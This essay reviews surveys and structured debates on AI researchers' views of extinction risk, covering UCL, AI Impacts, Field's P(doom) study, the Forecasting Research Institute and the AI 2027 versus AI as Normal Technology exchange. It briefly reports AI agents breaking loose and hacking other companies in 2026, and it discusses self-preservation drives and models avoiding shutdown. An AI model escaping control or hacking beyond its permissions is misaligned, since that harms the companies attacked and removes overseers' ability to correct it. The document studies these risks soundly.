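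In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3.4% mentioned existential risk (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could see a 5% chance of such an outcome and still worry most about something else.

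### One worry each

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, in four categories covering artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. Some only apply AI in another science, and a few are social scientists who study it.

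The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 respondents are only 4.3% of those invited. This low rate probably doesn't change the main result. If people who worry most about extinction were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6%, still well below the share for the most common worry.

For the open question, 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer. These are some of them:

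| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the figure for bias, the best-known subject of AI ethics, was only slightly higher. Anyone who uses these figures to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern would have to say nearly the same about bias.

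The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team separated "alignment and control", "advanced AI", unspecified "safety" and "disempowerment" from "existential risk", and the five together make up at most 12%. Bias, privacy and inequality also add up to about 12%, and four common subjects of critical AI (hype, concentrated power, the profit motive and technology companies) add up to about 14%. These groupings are rough, and some answers under "advanced AI" may not express fear. Still, none of the three communities can say that researchers at large mainly share its worries.

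The largest group of answers, nearly a quarter, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Karanam, who coded the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few gave a specific case. "Malicious use" could mean a faked video or an engineered virus, and safety researchers would count the virus among their own subjects.

About half the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Around 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Women named bias twice as often as men.

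### Researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, and found that researchers were far more optimistic than the public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. More than a third of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

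The researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. After those, the public worried about worse customer service and the researchers about people spending less time with one another. Both groups chose from the public survey's list, so they could agree only on harms its designers had thought of. The researchers came from all over the world, but the UCL team found no substantial differences when it looked at those in Britain.

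On some questions of power, researchers' views were closer to those of the industry's critics. Two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and most thought industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter would let companies train models on anything publicly available. But *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's earlier report on the same survey, says that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science. More AI researchers may sympathise with ethics researchers and critical scholars than read their work.

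### Asking for a probability

Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at five major AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. The team offered them $50, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

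Everyone who reached the question on long-run effects had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
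| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The answers are inconsistent. Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to AI causing extinction in any way, even though loss of control is only one way that could happen. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction, but their mean probability was much lower than extinction's. Respondents probably assigned less probability to bad outcomes because they had to leave some for good ones.

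Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Biased systems ranked sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Much like UCL's respondents, AI Impacts' were more concerned about misinformation than about an AI catastrophe.

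### How both results can be true

Suppose ten researchers put the probability of extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.3%, and four of the ten give at least 10%. These figures are all close to the real results. Suppose each researcher also thinks there is a 90% chance that disinformation will seriously damage elections. If asked for the most likely harm, all ten will name disinformation rather than extinction.

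Someone who also weighed the size of the harm would answer differently. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from disinformation. UCL's result therefore suggests that most researchers don't choose their worries this way, or don't take their own 5% estimate that literally. They may see extinction as remote, since two of the three questions about it had no time limit, or they may feel more able to do something about disinformation.

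A safety researcher could reply that few people would name a house fire as their greatest worry, but nearly everyone wants fire regulations. The comparison shows that a risk can deserve attention without being anyone's main worry, but it is limited because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody has a similar record for AI.

It is also unclear what people mean by 5%. Forecasting researchers found that college graduates gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. It concedes that many respondents may not have been thinking of literal extinction, as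 some of their written comments suggest.

### What each format measures

An open question shows what comes to mind first. People can name harms that the survey's designers never considered, but a risk they take seriously goes unrecorded if it comes to mind second. Asking for a probability shows how likely people think an event is, and it makes everyone consider that event, even those who had hardly thought about it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such requests treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide their uncertainty. The published results do show a wide spread of answers, though, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

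Ratings have the opposite weakness to the open question, because respondents don't have to choose between issues. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Almost every issue averaged about 2.5. The top five included both an ethics concern, bias in criminal justice, and a safety concern, failures of critical AI systems. The researchers rated both hiring bias and value alignment as less important than the American public did. 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, but the survey defined it broadly to include making systems more robust and trustworthy.

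Survey answers can depend more on who is asked than on the format of the question. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked a version of AI Impacts' question to people attending a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and replaced the blank space with seven ranges, only one of them below 5%. But the most likely reason for most of the difference is that the audience was self-selected. Only 8 of the 89 people in the analysis were faculty or academic researchers.

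### Choosing which number to quote

Writers who want to show that researchers are alarmed can choose from several accurate figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean estimate of 14.4%, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Readers could not tell from either figure that the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares give both the median and the mean, even though Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

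On the other side, Karanam uses the 3% against AI "doomers" and answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". An open question about people's greatest worry can't show that, because it misses those who are concerned about extinction but worry more about something else. Karanam does add that the 3% isn't the full story, because a larger group mentioned control or alignment.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks already of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That recommendation needs an argument about which risks are larger or easier to reduce, not just a count of people's main worries. Similarly, the AI Impacts median shows that concern about extinction is common among researchers, but not that the probability really is 5%.

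### Who counts as an AI researcher

Anyone who surveys "AI researchers" has to decide who counts as one, which is a form of boundary work. AI Impacts invited authors from the "top AI venues" to take its survey but left out FAccT and AIES. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that these are the top venues for AI and ethics. Zhang and colleagues sampled only two large machine-learning conferences and suggested that future surveys also include ethics experts and social scientists.

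The omission excludes people who publish only at the ethics conferences, while many safety researchers publish at the conferences that AI Impacts sampled. It probably made little difference to the headline median of 5%, because the 45th percentile of the extinction answers was also 5%, according to AI Impacts. If the survey had added one ethics researcher for every ten respondents, and all of them had answered zero, the median would have stayed the same and the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 14.7%. UCL's sample has a similar gap, since many ethics researchers post their work in arXiv's separate category for computers and society.

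Some people also decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions. He objected to their "AI-doomer" perspective, particularly to having to assume that someone will build a machine better than people at every task. That assumption appears in the question about long-run outcomes, which produced the lowest mean, but not in the three about extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because he thought vague talk of extinction distracted from more urgent problems. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

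Other critics point out that Open Philanthropy, which funds much of AI safety, helped pay for the AI Impacts survey. UCL's team had public funding, but it belongs to a department of science and technology studies, a field where AI ethics has some of its roots. These ties don't make the answers to either survey wrong, but they may help explain why the AI Impacts team asked about extinction and the UCL team asked about worries in general.

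Doubts about who replied have also come from AI Impacts' own side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts answers that the median was also 5% among people who had given the social effects of superhuman AI little or no thought, so people already worried about AI can't account for that figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that selection could also work the other way, because people optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it.

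Most researchers seem to care less about the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety than the camps do. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and 70% of respondents said it should. Half the respondents were given an extra example of such research, on measuring and reducing bias, but this made no significant difference to the answers. One extra example is a weak test, but there was no sign that researchers thought including work on bias made "safety" less worth supporting.

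### Surveys from before 2025

All this fieldwork is old by the standards of AI. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Since then, mathematics has been one of the subjects where AI has advanced fastest. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted.

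UCL's respondents answered before companies widely sold agents that carry out long tasks on their own. None of the team's published categories is specifically about such agents or about emotional dependence on chatbots. Researchers may now worry more about loss of control, present harms, or both. The 2024 answers also don't establish how many researchers still see hype as the main problem.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and the AI Impacts blog had not published them by January 2026. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) took place in August and September 2025, but they concern the automation of AI research and cannot replace a large survey.

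Public warnings about AI have become stronger. In September 2026, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The researcher gave this estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar fears. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But people at the centre of AI safety were already worried in 2023, so their statements are weak evidence of what the typical computer-vision researcher thinks.

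A newer survey offers better evidence that opinion has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster. Some of the increase may come from the difference in questions, because AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future and did not offer stopping as an option.

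## Surveys and structured debates that compare the camps directly

The large surveys show what AI researchers in general think. In several smaller studies, people on different sides answered the same questions or debated each other. These studies suggest that researchers disagree less about how serious the main risks are than about how to study them, whether people could control a very capable system, and how soon one will arrive.

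### Four risks, rated by four disciplines

In August 2026 Bo and colleagues published a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 17 of whom they also interviewed. Thirty-two respondents described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which mostly means philosophy. These areas are disciplines rather than camps, so the technical group includes alignment researchers but might also include an engineer who builds fairness tools. Seventy-seven respondents named more than one area.

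All respondents rated the risk of four scenarios. In the first, programmers lose their skills because they rely on AI. In the second, languages die out because AI works best in English. In the third, biased systems spread inequality through courts, hospitals and hiring. In the fourth, an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the future from humans or kills everyone. Respondents rated the last two scenarios as greater risks than the first two, and risk ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines for any scenario.

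Two things weaken this result. Bo and colleagues asked for a single rating of likelihood multiplied by severity, so a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely but uniquely terrible could give the same answer as one who thinks it fairly likely. Each of the main groups also had about 30 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The disciplines did disagree about timing, with governance researchers more inclined than the others to say that the harms had already appeared, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

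They also disagreed about methods. For each scenario, respondents rated the usefulness of research with human participants, such as testing a new feature on users, and of research without them, such as an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the difference between the two ratings. Adding up its coefficients gives the predicted advantage of human research in each case, in points on the five-point scale:

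| Scenario | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of languages | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The 0.32-point gap between the columns is modest, though chance alone would produce one this large less than 2% of the time. Technical researchers still slightly preferred human research for studying bias. The difference in collaboration was larger. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical researchers (Z = −3.57) or governance researchers (Z = −3.45) did. Dividing the Z values by the square root of the number of people compared gives effect sizes of about 0.47 and 0.46, where 0.5 is conventionally large.

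The interviews suggest that researchers prefer technical methods partly because of money. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a study of people working with AI that would have cost $300,000, and dropped it after losing a grant. Reputation also matters. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Some of the harshest criticism of human research came from people who want more of it, including a governance researcher who called existing trials of how people use AI poorly designed.

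Interviewees liked the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) but doubted that it was bringing the fields together. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through this conference, so they probably missed the people who want nothing to do with the other side. The researchers expect the divisions to be deeper than they measured.

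### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind different estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field invited 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

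Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view expect AI to have no goals of its own, think anyone can switch it off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to try to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about that. Each cluster is a set of beliefs that tend to go together. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two extremes, so the clusters don't show that experts form two camps.

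| Average agreement | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

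The professions hardly differ over whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ much more over whether people could still turn it off. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it.

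The safety column probably describes about seven people. If seven people answer in whole numbers, their average is a multiple of one seventh, and all nine of the safety group's averages fit this pattern (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). If two people changed their answers, any of these figures could move noticeably.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight means ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this idea fairly well, 15% thought that anyone can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than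 from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which explains only about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find an idea alarming may be more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. Safety researchers also know these terms because of their jobs. Only 20 to 26 respondents knew scalable oversight fairly well. If that group included all seven safety researchers, excluding them would leave about 22% agreeing about the off switch and shrink the gap from 26 points to 19.

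An experiment in the same survey did not support the ignorance explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read, then asked for their views again. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None clearly changed respondents' views. However, 87 people were left at that stage, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been visible. A few minutes' reading may also not be enough to change anyone's mind.

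### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave the two sides much more time in a 2022 tournament. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments.

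So the Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents try to work out together why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise that opponent's view.

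| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
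| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics said. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason their forecasts differed.

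Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. A good crux is a question on which the sides expect different answers. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The concerned forecaster is 80% sure that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, and would move to 26% if it did and 21% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the ability a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it appeared and 0.5% if it didn't. Either way, the gap would shrink to 20.5 points. If both had thought the ability equally likely, their changes of mind would cancel out on average and the expected gap would still be 24 points.

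The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress on many other abilities, which people argue about constantly, would narrow the gap less.

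By the participants' own reckoning, then, events before 2030 explain little of the gap. Most of it came from expectations about the more distant future:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people at everything
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every last person will remain difficult
- how well society will respond to the danger

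The two groups reached these positions from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals.

The failure to converge is less unusual than it sounds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. The sceptics also did not think the risk was negligible. One called 1% "a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

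The project examined disagreements about facts, and its sceptics were mostly forecasters rather than ethics researchers, so it can't explain the parts of the dispute that come from values or power. An ethics researcher might accept the concerned group's 20% estimate and still object to letting AI companies decide how to respond.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 results from its regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, the superforecasters were the more cautious group. Part of the change may come from who counts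 as an expert, because economists and policy researchers may expect slower progress than AI specialists.

These dates are late partly because the definition of AGI is strict. AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Respondents also have to predict what their fellow panellists will say. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers noticed an error involving a question of this kind.

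Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since summer 2025. On a scale of importance where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

### Two teams compare their forecasts

In April 2025 two long essays made opposite predictions and became shorthand for the argument about speed. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes companies automating AI research and soon building superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" and object to treating it as something like a separate species. Their distinction is close to Field's contrast between tools and agents. The *AI 2027* team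 replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the dispute was "paradigmatic", because they expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams attended a workshop meant to identify strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. That November, the two teams published 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

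Both teams thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still fail at booking a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They also agreed that companies should accept independent audits, publish their safety measures and protect whistleblowers, and that governments should watch for any company that automates its research in secret.

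The remaining disagreements were mostly about what happens later:

| Subject | *AI 2027* team | *AI as Normal Technology* team |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI arrives | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not any time soon |
| How it could arise | Companies automate AI research | Slowly, through feedback from the real world |
| Jobs | AI eventually does virtually all of them better | People still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
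| Alignment | Essential, because other controls will fail against superhuman AI | Helpful alongside other controls |

This was not strictly an agreement between AI safety and AI ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor share the critics' suspicion of hype but belong to neither camp, and nobody signed on behalf of critical AI. None of the 11 points mentions discrimination or data workers, and many critical scholars would reject the point that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Still, two people who doubt forecasts of superintelligence want the same audits as three people who fear it.

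### Doubts that events have overtaken

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system did so in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The experts, who were more worried, came closer, but their forecast was still five years too late.

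AI almost reached the 2026 panel's year-end forecast within weeks. The Institute asked panelists to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

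The two teams' joint statement also became outdated quickly. They did not expect AI to be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but within a year AI was solving important open problems in mathematics. These results also contradict one of Field's respondents, who had written that language models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) withdrew a related claim, which de Neufville had made in 2025, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition.

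Some forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. Of the five well-known predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only the one about the Olympiad medal came true. The failures include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are far too few to judge either side, but they show that critics had good reason to distrust some of the most prominent claims.

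Events have also begun to bear on whether people can always turn AI off. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a follow-up to the book of the same name, that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. This is close to what the sceptics in the Institute's project said would worry them, since they trusted demonstrations more than theory. Asking those 11 people the same question again would show whether they changed their minds as they had predicted.

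None of this settles the argument about extinction, because both sides in that project already expected very powerful AI by 2100. Faster progress undermines the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have dangerous goals or that society will fail to respond.

### What they still dispute

The main factual dispute is now about whether AI can take over AI research, and what would follow if it did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a proof or a program that must pass tests, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out research projects and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would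 make this one of the few disagreements that is measured regularly.

The sides also disagree about how quickly the rest of society would change if AI did automate research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly tend to ignore the trials, while others cite them as if they settled the question. The three researchers would rather ask how to make trials faster. The *AI 2027* team thinks an AI far more capable than any scientist would get around such obstacles in ways nobody has thought of.

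These expectations lead to different policies. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan object to relying mainly on a slowdown to keep society safe. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence.

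They also criticise people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to limit the use of AI to protect them. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. They don't name a camp, but the description would fit some critical scholars. A critical scholar could reply that someone can oppose a sentencing algorithm without being satisfied with the courts. The objection may be to who owns the algorithm and who can appeal against it, and neither faster progress nor a better forecast would resolve that.

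## Fieldwork and studies of public controversy

Surveys record what researchers believe, but not how they came to believe it or whom they trusted. Counts of papers also miss this. For example, a co-authorship network would not show that a student posted an idea on a forum, a well-known researcher praised it and a grant followed. Fieldworkers try to learn about such events directly by interviewing people, reading what they write for one another and watching how they recruit newcomers. Controversy studies start from a public dispute and trace who took part, what they contested and how they framed the issue.

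Both methods are better for learning how something happens than how often it happens. A fieldworker who meets ten people who joined AI safety after reading the same book has learned one way people enter the field, but not what share of the field entered that way.

### The epistemic culture of AI safety

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes the AI safety community's epistemic culture, the shared habits by which it decides what counts as knowledge and whom to trust. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalled that they began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried supported longtermist causes. This was a practical way to find the field's organisations, but it may have made the field look closer to effective altruism than it was, because researchers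 on university or company salaries had less need of such grants.

According to a summary of Ahmed's talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, four activities hold the community together. One is online community-building, through forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours, a careers site that grew out of effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed describes its early advice as saying that plenty of people were working on AI ethics and hardly anyone on existential risk, so a newcomer could do more good in safety. A student persuaded by this reasoning could choose safety without thinking AI ethics unimportant.

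The second activity, forecasting, adds urgency because someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has a reason to leave a slower career. The third is research, which safety researchers post on forums without peer review and others quickly build on. Finally, prize competitions let a funder choose a question and reward the answers its judges like best.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, find a job through the careers site, publish on a forum and later help judge a prize. Members also move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to shape the discussion of AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises the study as describing a fairly small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized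 influence on policy.

Fieldwork is especially useful for learning what people mean by their own labels. In 2019, Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. A questionnaire would have recorded them as outsiders. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and says many people seemed to want a place to discuss AI's dangers without stigma. If so, academics' past contempt for alignment research probably helped create the closed circle they now criticise.

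The claim about influence is harder to establish than the claim about culture. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. But ChatGPT had just come out, and Ahmed says that it alarmed people who had been sceptical, so ministers might have acted without the safety community. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees signs of the community's political influence but doubts that anyone can say how much it has achieved. Comparing new policies with proposals that safety and ethics organisations had already published would help, because ChatGPT alone could worry a minister but would not lead the minister to the same detailed measure.

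Ahmed is open about her critical position. She once worked at AI Now, and on the podcast she called ChatGPT's public release a marketing stunt and took up Gebru and Torres's argument that the pursuit of AGI is a eugenicist project. She also credits the safety community with some useful technical work, such as watermarks for AI-written text, and agrees with a friend who thinks things could "get really weird really soon". She would like prominent safety figures to say publicly what the world loses in money, time and careers if they are wrong. That is a fair question, though safety researchers could ask their critics the equivalent.

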